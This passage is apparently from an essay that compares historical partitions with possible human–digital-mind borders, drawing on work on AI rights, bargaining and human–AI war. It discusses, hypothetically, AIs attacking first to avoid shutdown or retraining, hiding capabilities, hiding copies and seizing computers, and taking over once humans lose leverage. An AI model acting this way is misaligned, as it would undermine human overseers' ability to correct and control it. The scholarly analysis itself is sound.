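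Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, discuss a similar compromise over resources. They imagine digital minds that could get far more well-being than humans from the same resources. If those minds received 99.99 per cent of all resources and humans 0.01 per cent, someone who wanted the greatest total well-being would lose almost nothing. Humans might still find this at least 90 per cent as good as having all the resources, because the total would be so large.

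Even so, this is much more generous to humans than a sanctuary. Bostrom and Shulman see a plausible case for giving every person at least a quadrillionth of the accessible universe's resources. If there are a septillion star systems, each person would get about a billion of them.

They also give a strong reason to doubt that a border between Earth and space would be stable. Nearly all future resources lie in space, so a society with access to them could soon dwarf one without. Instead of starting a damaging war early on, it could wait until it was overwhelmingly stronger and then get its way with little loss. A treaty that gave digital minds everything beyond Earth would give them this advantage.

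Nobody seems to have compared any of these separations with the partitions of Ireland, India, Palestine and Cyprus.

### One society for both

Bostrom and Shulman mostly look for terms on which humans and digital minds could live in the same society, though they offer their ideas very tentatively. Like Hanson's critic, they worry about the speed of digital life. If wars, revolutions and seizures of property came as often as they have in history, but on a digital timescale, a human would have to survive an implausible number of them in one lifetime. War might also be more tempting, because a conqueror who hacks a digital population can replace the minds and keep the computers running, whereas massacring a human population destroys its economic output.

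Their most original remedy is a "treaty bot", an AI that both sides trust to enforce an agreement permanently. It could apply terms that require judgment, such as a promise to respect a minority's rights. The two sides could build it together, or the less capable side could design it and the more capable side inspect it. The second approach makes it harder for the more capable side to hide a flaw, but humans, as the less capable side, might be unable to build a good enough bot.

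Digital minds pose a problem for elections because they can copy themselves. If one mind and its copies doubled in number every day, they would outnumber a million voters in 20 days. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that a society able to mass-produce minds must either change the rule of one person, one vote or regulate copying. They also want society to be able to inspect any computer that could hold a digital mind, because its owner could imprison or abuse someone there unseen. An AI inspector could report whether a crime was taking place and delete everything else it had learned. A separate digital state would avoid the voting problem, but it could refuse to admit such inspectors.

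Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, argue that an AI system could be a person without having any feelings. Their test for personhood, taken from the philosopher John Rawls, requires a sense of justice and a conception of what makes a life good. They do not think any current system passes. If one did, they would recognise it as a person but would not simply give it human rights, because it might differ from humans in what makes it the same individual over time, what it needs to survive and why it cooperates. They picture humans and artificial persons sharing one political community, and think a new political philosophy would be needed to work out what each owed the other.

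*AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) also keeps everyone in one legal order, but gives human safety priority. AI persons would have rights and due process, while humans would keep an absolute right to have their governments protect them from harm by AI. The proposal treats switching off an AI person as a long pause, since computers already pause between clock ticks. On that view, it is less drastic than killing a human, provided that someone eventually switches the AI on again.

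*Ten arguments for digital minds governance* argues that a state is illegitimate if it upholds the rights of only a small part of its population. A country that denied digital minds rights could soon be in that position if it let a company mass-produce them on its territory. This is a good argument against ruling digital minds without rights, but it does not settle whether they should become citizens or govern themselves.

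### Legal rights and the gains from trade

The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argued in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024) that humans should, for their own safety, give advanced AI systems some legal rights. They expect some of these systems to have goals that humans do not share. Humans would then want to switch them off or retrain them, and the AIs would have reason to attack first.

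Game theorists call this kind of situation a prisoner's dilemma. The following payoffs are invented, with the humans' payoff first in each pair:

| | AIs hold back | AIs attack |
|---|---|---|
| Humans hold back | 50, 50 | 0, 90 |
| Humans attack | 90, 0 | 20, 20 |

Whatever the AIs do, humans get more by attacking, and the same is true for the AIs. So both sides attack and get 20 each, although they could have had 50 each.

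Salib and Goldstein would give AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as corporations already can. They think a right not to suffer needless harm would do little to prevent war, because it would give humans and AIs nothing to trade. With contracts and property, the two sides could make many small deals over a long period, and a war would end the gains from those deals.

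Suppose trade is worth 10 a year to each side for as long as both hold back. Over ten years, peace is then worth 150 to each, more than the 90 from a surprise attack. But a side that expects the other to attack still does better by attacking first, which gets it 20, than by holding back, which gets it nothing. So trade can keep the peace only if each side believes the other will hold back.

The result also depends on how long the trade will last. If the AIs expect to need nothing from humans after three years, peace is worth only 80 to them, and they do better by attacking. In Tegmark's scenario, the machines already need nothing from humans.

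*Against Coercion* (2026), which also proposes a contract between humans and AIs, is more optimistic about what humans can offer. It lists energy, microchips, mechanical parts and knowledge from a long biological and social history. In return, AIs would add to human wealth and science. However, advanced AIs might learn to build power stations and chip factories for themselves.

Economists would answer that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything, because each can specialise in what it does relatively well. This is true, but the weaker party may still earn too little to live on. Hanson compares this to horses losing nearly all their transport work to cars. He thinks ems would leave humans fewer jobs than machines very unlike humans would, because ems are such close substitutes for people.

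Giving digital minds legal rights could also create dangers. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) makes a case for much the same rights as Salib and Goldstein propose, mainly because they could prevent serious injustice. It also warns that some rights would make a takeover easier by giving digital people more legitimate power. *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy* accepts that humans might lose most of their influence but denies that they would necessarily be worse off. It compares them to aristocrats who adapted as their class declined, although those aristocrats lived among other humans with much the same needs.

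### Not creating digital minds yet

The surest way to avoid conflict with digital minds is not to create any. In 2021 the philosopher Thomas Metzinger called for a worldwide ban until 2050 on research that aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks producing it. He was mainly concerned that such research could cause suffering on an enormous scale.

*Three kinds of digital minds governance* gives two more reasons for prevention. If digital minds existed, the measures that keep humans safe from AI might conflict with the minds' interests. Prevention might also be a compromise between people who care about digital minds and people who do not. The essay contrasts prevention with protecting digital minds from mistreatment and with bringing them into society through property rights or votes. It mentions self-government by digital minds only in a note.

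A ban would be hard to enforce. Companies might want to create digital minds for profit, and could move to a country that allowed it. They could also hide or remove the features that inspectors look for, while leaving the mind intact. If only some countries banned digital minds, the minds might become concentrated in the others, producing a territorial separation that nobody had planned.

It is also unclear what a ban should cover. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar think artificial persons would probably have to be designed deliberately, which should make them easier to avoid. But if they are right that a person need not be conscious, a ban like Metzinger's on conscious machines might not prevent artificial persons. *Three kinds of digital minds governance* warns that governments may not be able to start with simple minds that need only basic protection. Today's most advanced AI models already reason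 and act in complex ways, so if a similar model turned out to matter morally, it might immediately have a claim to much more than that.

Bostrom and Shulman would not accept a permanent ban, because they think superintelligent digital minds should eventually exist and help to shape the future. But they support regulating the creation of dangerous AI until society can defend itself. A temporary ban would postpone the choice between separate and shared government, giving people more time to make it.

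## Whether the lessons of partition carry over to a human–digital border

The people displaced by partition each had one body and usually one home, whereas a digital mind could run on several computers at once and might not care where they were. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (Goldstein, 2025) and *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) model how humans and AI might bargain or fight, but neither paper compares them with the peoples of Ireland, India, Palestine or Cyprus. Applying the history of partition to digital minds therefore relies heavily on inference.

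### The argument, premise by premise

An argument like Kaufmann's for a human–digital partition would need six premises:

1. Humans and digital minds will be two groups that fear each other, and no authority will be able to protect both.
2. Each will be less able to harm the other if they live apart.
3. Someone can draw a border that both sides accept and that stays up to date.
4. Nearly everyone will end up on their own group's side.
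5. Once apart, the two populations will have little to fight over.
6. The process of separating them will not start a war.

If all six are true, separate governments should make war less likely. Critics who cite Punjab as a warning also depend on an analogy, so they have to show that whatever caused the killing there would also be present between humans and digital minds.

Some proposals would not count as partitions by O'Leary's definition, because the border would not cut through anyone's homeland. Goldstein suggests giving AI systems a state of their own in a place such as Antarctica, which has no permanent residents, though seven countries claim parts of it. Space has no permanent residents either. This makes the digital case easier, because nobody could have offered the Muslim League or the Ulster unionists uninhabited land. But an upload of a woman from Derry might still think of Derry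 as home, and she would probably regard a move to Antarctica as expulsion.

### Whether there would be two groups

Goldstein thinks AIs and humans could come to resemble two ethnic groups in one country, especially if humans enslave AIs or blame them for lost jobs. He cites research on groups that lived together peacefully until one began to fear for its status or survival. Fear alone is not enough for Kaufmann's argument, which depends on a war having already hardened people's identities. *When Will We Part with Partition Theory?* argues that, even for human groups, the theory rests on flawed premises and weak evidence.

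Digital minds might have little in common. Some could be uploads from rival nations, and others could be AI systems built by competing companies. Goldstein suggests encouraging such differences by giving each AI system a strong national identity within a human state, so that it does not identify with an AI government instead.

Fearon argues that nations form partly in response to what powerful states reward, so an offer of territory might give digital minds a reason to organise as one people. A defender of partition could reply that they may organise anyway. Goldstein describes how AIs might move from strikes to shared funds, then to police forces and taxes. If that is likely, one digital government that can sign a treaty may be better than many armed groups that cannot. The order of events would still differ from the four partitions, where national movements came before the border.

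### Whether distance would remove the motive to strike first

In the ethnic security dilemma, each side can gain by attacking exposed villages before the other does. Distance reduces this danger because armies usually get weaker the farther they travel from home. Goldstein sees no obvious equivalent in a conflict between humans and AIs. An attack over a network is about as difficult whether the target is ten kilometres away or ten thousand. He adds that data centres may be in human cities, where nobody could bomb them without killing many civilians.

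Bostrom and Shulman point out that a single cyberattack can hit many targets if they share a weakness. Thirty raiders in the invented district could empty only one village at a time. If a digital state ran the same software in 1,000 data centres, an attacker who found one flaw might be able to enter all of them on the same night, and building another 1,000 with the same software would not help. Bostrom and Shulman also warn that peace would be less stable if it became harder to tell who was behind an attack. A criminal gang could start a war between two governments that both wanted to avoid one.

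A defender of partition could answer that governments can cut cables. If the two populations shared only a few guarded links, an attacker would have fewer ways in, and robots or soldiers would still have to cross real ground. This is reasonable, but most of the trade that Salib and Goldstein (2026) expect to keep the peace would probably pass through the same links, so restricting them would also reduce trade and leave each side with less to lose by attacking.

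*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) describes a game in which humans either trust an artificial general intelligence or pre-emptively shut it down. They do best by trusting a cooperative system and worst by trusting a hostile one. Moving the system elsewhere changes this choice only if the move makes an attack less likely to succeed.

Goldstein's best argument for an AI territory is that humans and AIs could fight over its border instead of fighting a total war. This argument holds even if the territory is hard to defend. He thinks wars stay limited partly because both sides recognise certain stopping points, such as a coastline or the rule against using nuclear weapons. AIs might have no cities, civilians or land that correspond to ours, so without a territory neither side would know what restraint to expect from the other.

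He illustrates this with a game in which each side gets 0.4 if both limit the war and 0.1 if both fight without limits. If only one shows restraint, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. With these numbers, restraint is the better choice for each side only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to show restraint too. A clear border might give them that confidence, much as the Green Line gives soldiers in Cyprus a place to stop. But it would not help stop an attack over a network unless both sides also agreed what counted as crossing it.

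### A stronger neighbour and nobody above both

Goldstein uses a standard model in which two sides can divide some resources or fight over them. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a war would destroy 20 per cent of the resources, and humans have a 60 per cent chance of winning the rest. War is then worth 0.6 × 0.8, or 48 per cent of the original total, to humans and 32 per cent to the AIs. Both would do better with any division that gave humans between 48 and 68 per cent, and a border could be one way to arrange such a division.

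A division only works if the two sides roughly agree about who would win a war. If each side thinks it has a 70 per cent chance, each expects to get 56 per cent of what is at stake by fighting, and no division can give both of them that much. Goldstein thinks this kind of disagreement is especially likely between humans and AIs, because AI capabilities are hard to measure, there has been no earlier war to learn from, and many people may assume that AIs will always be docile.

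The balance of power could also change. Suppose humans expect their chance of winning a war to fall from 60 to 10 per cent. The AIs could later expect to get 72 per cent of what is at stake by fighting, so a new agreement would leave humans with at most 28 per cent. Humans might prefer to attack now, while war is still worth 48 per cent to them, and AIs who foresaw this might attack first. Posen thought Serbia had a similar incentive in 1991 to attack before its advantage shrank, but Goldstein expects AI capabilities to rise faster, and perhaps in sudden jumps.

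A border might make the problem worse. Humans who share a country with digital minds can at least try to regulate how quickly those minds improve. If the minds have their own country, humans have to persuade its government or invade it. Goldstein says some bargains are hard to strike because they would themselves change the balance of power, and gives bargains over the Golan Heights and an AI's off-switch as examples. A bargain over a territory full of data centres would probably be another.

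In a related model by Mohseni, humans halt the transition to more capable and independent AI if they expect a worse deal afterwards, even when both sides could have gained by continuing. A promise that bound the AI to agreed terms after the transition would avoid this, and Mohseni recommends creating such commitments while humans still have the power to halt. A defender of partition could argue that a border treaty is such a commitment and should be signed soon.

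But someone would have to enforce the treaty. Humans and digital minds would have no equivalent of NATO, which Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl partly credit for the peace in Cyprus. Mohseni argues that once humans have lost their leverage, the enforcer has to be another AI or a constraint inside the AI itself. In either case, humans are safe only if the AI's values are good enough. *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) also holds that humans could not enforce an agreement once AI had surpassed them. Tools for making binding commitments can also backfire, because rivals may race to commit themselves first (*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, 2025).

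Perhaps the best reply is that the world has nearly 200 human states and could have several digital ones, so a digital state that attacked a human neighbour might face an alliance of humans and other digital minds. Weak countries have often survived through such alliances. An alliance would not save them from an opponent stronger than everyone else combined. Goldstein leaves out this case because he thinks strategic models tell us little about "humans who step on ant-hills". Overall, the promise of peace looks harder to keep than it was in Cyprus, where the side that most wanted to change the border was also the weaker one. With digital minds, that side could easily be the stronger.

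### Counting a population that can copy itself

The census that Britain used to divide Punjab and Bengal was six years old. Suppose a million digital minds double in number every year, while the human population stays at about 8 billion:

| Years from now | Digital minds | Share of the combined population |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 million | 0.01% |
| 5 | 32 million | 0.4% |
| 10 | 1.02 billion | 11% |
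| 13 | 8.2 billion | 51% |
| 15 | 33 billion | 80% |

A six-year-old count of digital minds would be too low by a factor of 64. A treaty that gave each side land or energy in proportion to its population could be badly out of date within a few years.

The prospect of a count might also lead each side to race to raise its share of the population, as it could in the invented district. Digital minds could do this by making copies of themselves, without killing anyone or driving them out. But humans could not have children fast enough to keep up, so they might seize computers or cut off the power instead.

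Negotiators could avoid this by agreeing on fixed shares that did not depend on population size. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that closely related copies might hold some rights collectively, and that the law might limit the political power of illegally made copies. A million copies of one mind could then count as a single party. A digital government could also decide how many minds to create, which human governments have never done with much precision.

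If a digital population doubled every year on a fixed energy supply, each mind's share would fall to about a thousandth of its original size after ten years. *Ten arguments for digital minds governance* notes that protecting digital minds may take many resources even if copying them takes few. A poor and crowded digital state would have reason to want more territory.

Copying could also change what the population wants. In Mohseni's model, AI variants that keep more resources spread faster, so variants that share with humans can die out. Suppose friendly variants leave 10 per cent of their resources to humans, and inspectors confiscate a quarter of the resources of any selfish variant they catch. The inspectors have to catch more than 40 per cent of the selfish variants to stop them from spreading. Inspectors drawn from the same population may become less reliable as it changes. Suppose they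 would catch 80 per cent if every inspector were honest. By Mohseni's formula, the selfish variants take over once they make up more than half of the population.

Humans would find it difficult to inspect computers in another country, so they would depend on the digital government to do it. Opinion in Pakistan could turn against the border, but there, as in the other earlier partitions, the people who accepted it could not be outnumbered by copied minds within a few years. A stable border would therefore be harder to draw than any of Radcliffe's, unless both sides agreed to limit copying and could check that the limit held.

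### Moving minds when the machines stay put

In 1947, refugees in Punjab walked for days or weeks, but a digital mind might cross a border in the time it takes to send a large file. Bostrom and Shulman think a mind can survive a move from one computer to another, and that the move need not be wrong if the mind consents. If they are right, digital minds could avoid nearly all the hunger, disease and violence that those refugees suffered.

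*AI Rights with an Off-Switch* is more cautious and does not assume that a system would remain the same individual if it ran on a different server. If it would not, deporting a digital mind to a server across the border would kill it and create a replacement. Sending a file also leaves the original behind, so unless somebody deleted it, there would be two minds, one on each side of the border.

Digital minds would still run on computers that have a physical location. If those computers stay in human cities and only the minds' government changes, the two populations remain within each other's reach, and Kaufmann's theory gives no reason to expect more peace. Moving the minds to Antarctica or into orbit would require building machines for them first, which could take many years. Bostrom and Shulman add that groups of like-minded AIs could spread across several countries, which would make them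 hard for any one state to control.

The two sides would also have to agree on who counted as digital. A rule as crude as the religious test used in the 1923 Greek-Turkish population exchange might put an upload who had a human childhood on the same side as an AI that had never had a body. Governments already disagree about much simpler machines. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) notes that Saudi Arabia granted "citizenship" to a robot in 2017, while Utah passed a law in 2024 denying robots legal personhood.

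Digital minds could travel far more easily than human refugees, but it would be harder to know when the transfer was complete. A government could count the Muslims left in Amritsar. To show that no digital minds remained, it would have to search every computer that could run one and find every backup. Johnson's standard of near-complete separation would therefore be very hard to apply.

### Who would be left on the wrong side

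Uploads with living families would probably be the easiest minority to help. An uploaded woman in the digital state could talk to her children every evening and hold dual citizenship, as people in Northern Ireland can. Dual citizenship would need a rule against voting more than once, because she could make a thousand copies of herself before an election. The two legal systems might also disagree about who her family was. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* predicts that some places may ban marriages between humans and robots while others allow them.

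Some humans would depend on the digital side for medical care, income or companionship, and others might live there to maintain the power stations. They could end up like the Greek Cypriots of the Karpas peninsula, under a government that saw little value in them. Human governments might feel obliged to intervene, and *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* argues that international law already gives states a responsibility to protect humans from being killed or harmed by AI. Every human state would then have some claim to be a kin state, which could deter mistreatment or provide a pretext for war.

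Digital minds that humans still owned would be the most dangerous case. Their owners might regard them as equipment, while the digital state regarded them as its own people in captivity. That state could try to rescue them without an army by copying them out through the network, which the owners would call theft. Bostrom and Shulman think pirating a digital mind can amount to kidnapping. If so, people on the human side could create a new captive minority years after the border opened by stealing one file and running it many times.

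A defender of partition could propose that humans keep only software that is not a mind, but that would require criteria for separating AI persons from tools. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* calls finding such criteria the first challenge. Until someone finds them, the two governments could disagree in good faith about whether a building held ten thousand captives or none.

### Whether hostages would keep the peace

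The hostage theory relied on each state's fear of revenge against its own people across the border. Goldstein thinks humans and AIs may lack this kind of restraint. If there were no AI civilians, humans would have nothing similar to spare in return for the safety of human civilians.

A partition that left digital minds on human computers would give humans something to threaten. Goldstein suggests creating a balance of threats on purpose, borrowing from the physicist Leo Szilard's 1955 proposal that nuclear powers publish price lists for attacks. In Goldstein's version, each human city might be paired with a cluster of AI computers that humans would destroy if the AIs attacked the city. These threats would be clearer than those of 1947, because two governments would control the retaliation instead of a crowd of refugees.

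The threat might still fail, because a digital mind with a safe backup across the border would lose only its most recent memories if someone destroyed its computer. Bostrom and Shulman expect that some groups of AIs might not mind losing individuals as long as the group survived. A human city has no backup, so the humans would risk far more than the AIs.

Other digital minds might care a great deal about captive copies, because a captor could do much worse than delete them. If so, the theory would have its old weakness, since anyone with a stolen file and a powerful computer could mistreat a captive and leave others to suffer the revenge. Such a person might be harder to catch than a gang in 1947. This suggests that hostages would be a less reliable protection than they were in Bengal, where the protection did not last long.

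### Electricity, water and chips

Data centres need a lot of electricity, and many use water for cooling. If the human and digital populations shared a river or a power grid, they could argue over it as India and Pakistan do over the Indus. Nehru and Ayub Khan could divide whole rivers between their countries, and engineers can divide a power grid. The supply chain for advanced chips would be harder to divide because it depends on specialised factories and suppliers in several countries, so neither side could easily have a complete one of its own at first.

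This dependence could protect humans for a while. Mohseni models how humans could stay as well off as they were before AI, even if the AI does not care about them. Their leverage comes from what the AI would lose without human supplies and from the damage humans could do if talks failed. Suppose humans need 20 per cent of all resources. If the AI would lose 15 per cent of its output without their supplies and another 10 per cent in a conflict, they have enough leverage to make an agreement possible. If robots then take over most chip production and the loss from missing supplies falls to 5 per cent, the total is 15 per cent and the AI has no reason to give humans what they need. Mohseni compares this with the horses and mules of the United States, most of which disappeared after tractors and motor vehicles replaced them.

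He also shows that leverage may belong to only a few people. If several countries can sell the same input, they undercut one another until none gains from the sale. A country that alone controls a vital input can get good terms and need not share them. The human side of the border could therefore split, as unionism did when Ulster unionists accepted six counties and left southern unionists behind.

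Mohseni accepts that humans would keep what they have if AI took nothing from them, but worries that AIs could outbid them for land, energy and materials without violence. A border might help here, because a human government could forbid the sale of its land and power to the digital side. The survival of a farm or town would then no longer depend on the price a data centre would pay. Critics would answer that a ban works only while the stronger side respects it, and that an AI with insatiable goals would have a reason not to. On Earth, shared resources would probably be harder to divide than the Indus, but dividing them would be much easier if digital minds moved to space and built their own supply chain.

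### Claims to return

Many digital minds might not want to return to a particular place. A server is easier to replace than an orchard in Kyrenia, and a mind that lives in a virtual house can take an exact copy with it. Most claims over hardware could be settled with compensation. But uploads that remembered a street or a family grave would be different, and so would any humans displaced to make room for a digital territory.

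A digital population's claims after a partition might last longer than human ones, because its first generation might never die. Bostrom and Shulman want developers to store the most advanced AI systems so that they can be revived later, and think some may deserve compensation for the safety restrictions humans placed on them. The proposal is humane, but it means claimants could reappear decades after everyone else considered the matter closed. Copying would raise another difficulty, because a thousand copies could remember owning the same house.

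A court would even have to decide whose time to use when measuring a delay. A mind that ran as fast as Hanson's typical em would experience thirty-five years, the delay that counted against Greek Cypriot owners in Strasbourg, in less than two weeks of human time. None of this makes return impossible, and letting uploads visit would at least take few resources, but a rule that waited for the displaced generation to die would not work.

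### Between the announcement and the border

The ten weeks Mountbatten allowed for partitioning India would feel like more than 190 years to a mind running at 1,000 times human speed. The digital side could study the plan for weaknesses while human officials were still arranging their first meetings. Goldstein warns that fast AI decisions would force humans to decide quickly too, and that people make more mistakes when they hurry.

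Both sides would also have reasons to act before the deadline. Owners might delete digital minds or move them abroad rather than give them up, and digital minds might hide copies or take control of extra computers. In Mohseni's model, highly capable AIs may hide what they can do if they expect humans to stop them, even when their intentions are good. Human governments would then negotiate a border without knowing how strong the other side was.

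Supporters of separation could reply that if the computers were ready and the digital minds agreed to go, they might all move in a day, leaving far less time for panic than there was in India in 1947. Planners could also avoid several of Mountbatten's mistakes by publishing the final border in advance and finishing the new data centres before transferring any authority. But construction on that scale would be hard to miss, so the dangerous period would start as soon as building began.

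The reason for offering a territory would also matter. If Fearon is right that rewarding violence encourages more of it, conceding a digital state after an attack could lead to further attacks, perhaps from copies of the same system. A peacetime offer would avoid this, and humans would probably get better terms while digital minds still depended on them. But an early offer would not meet Kaufmann's later standard, because it would come long before anyone could show that mass killing was almost certain.
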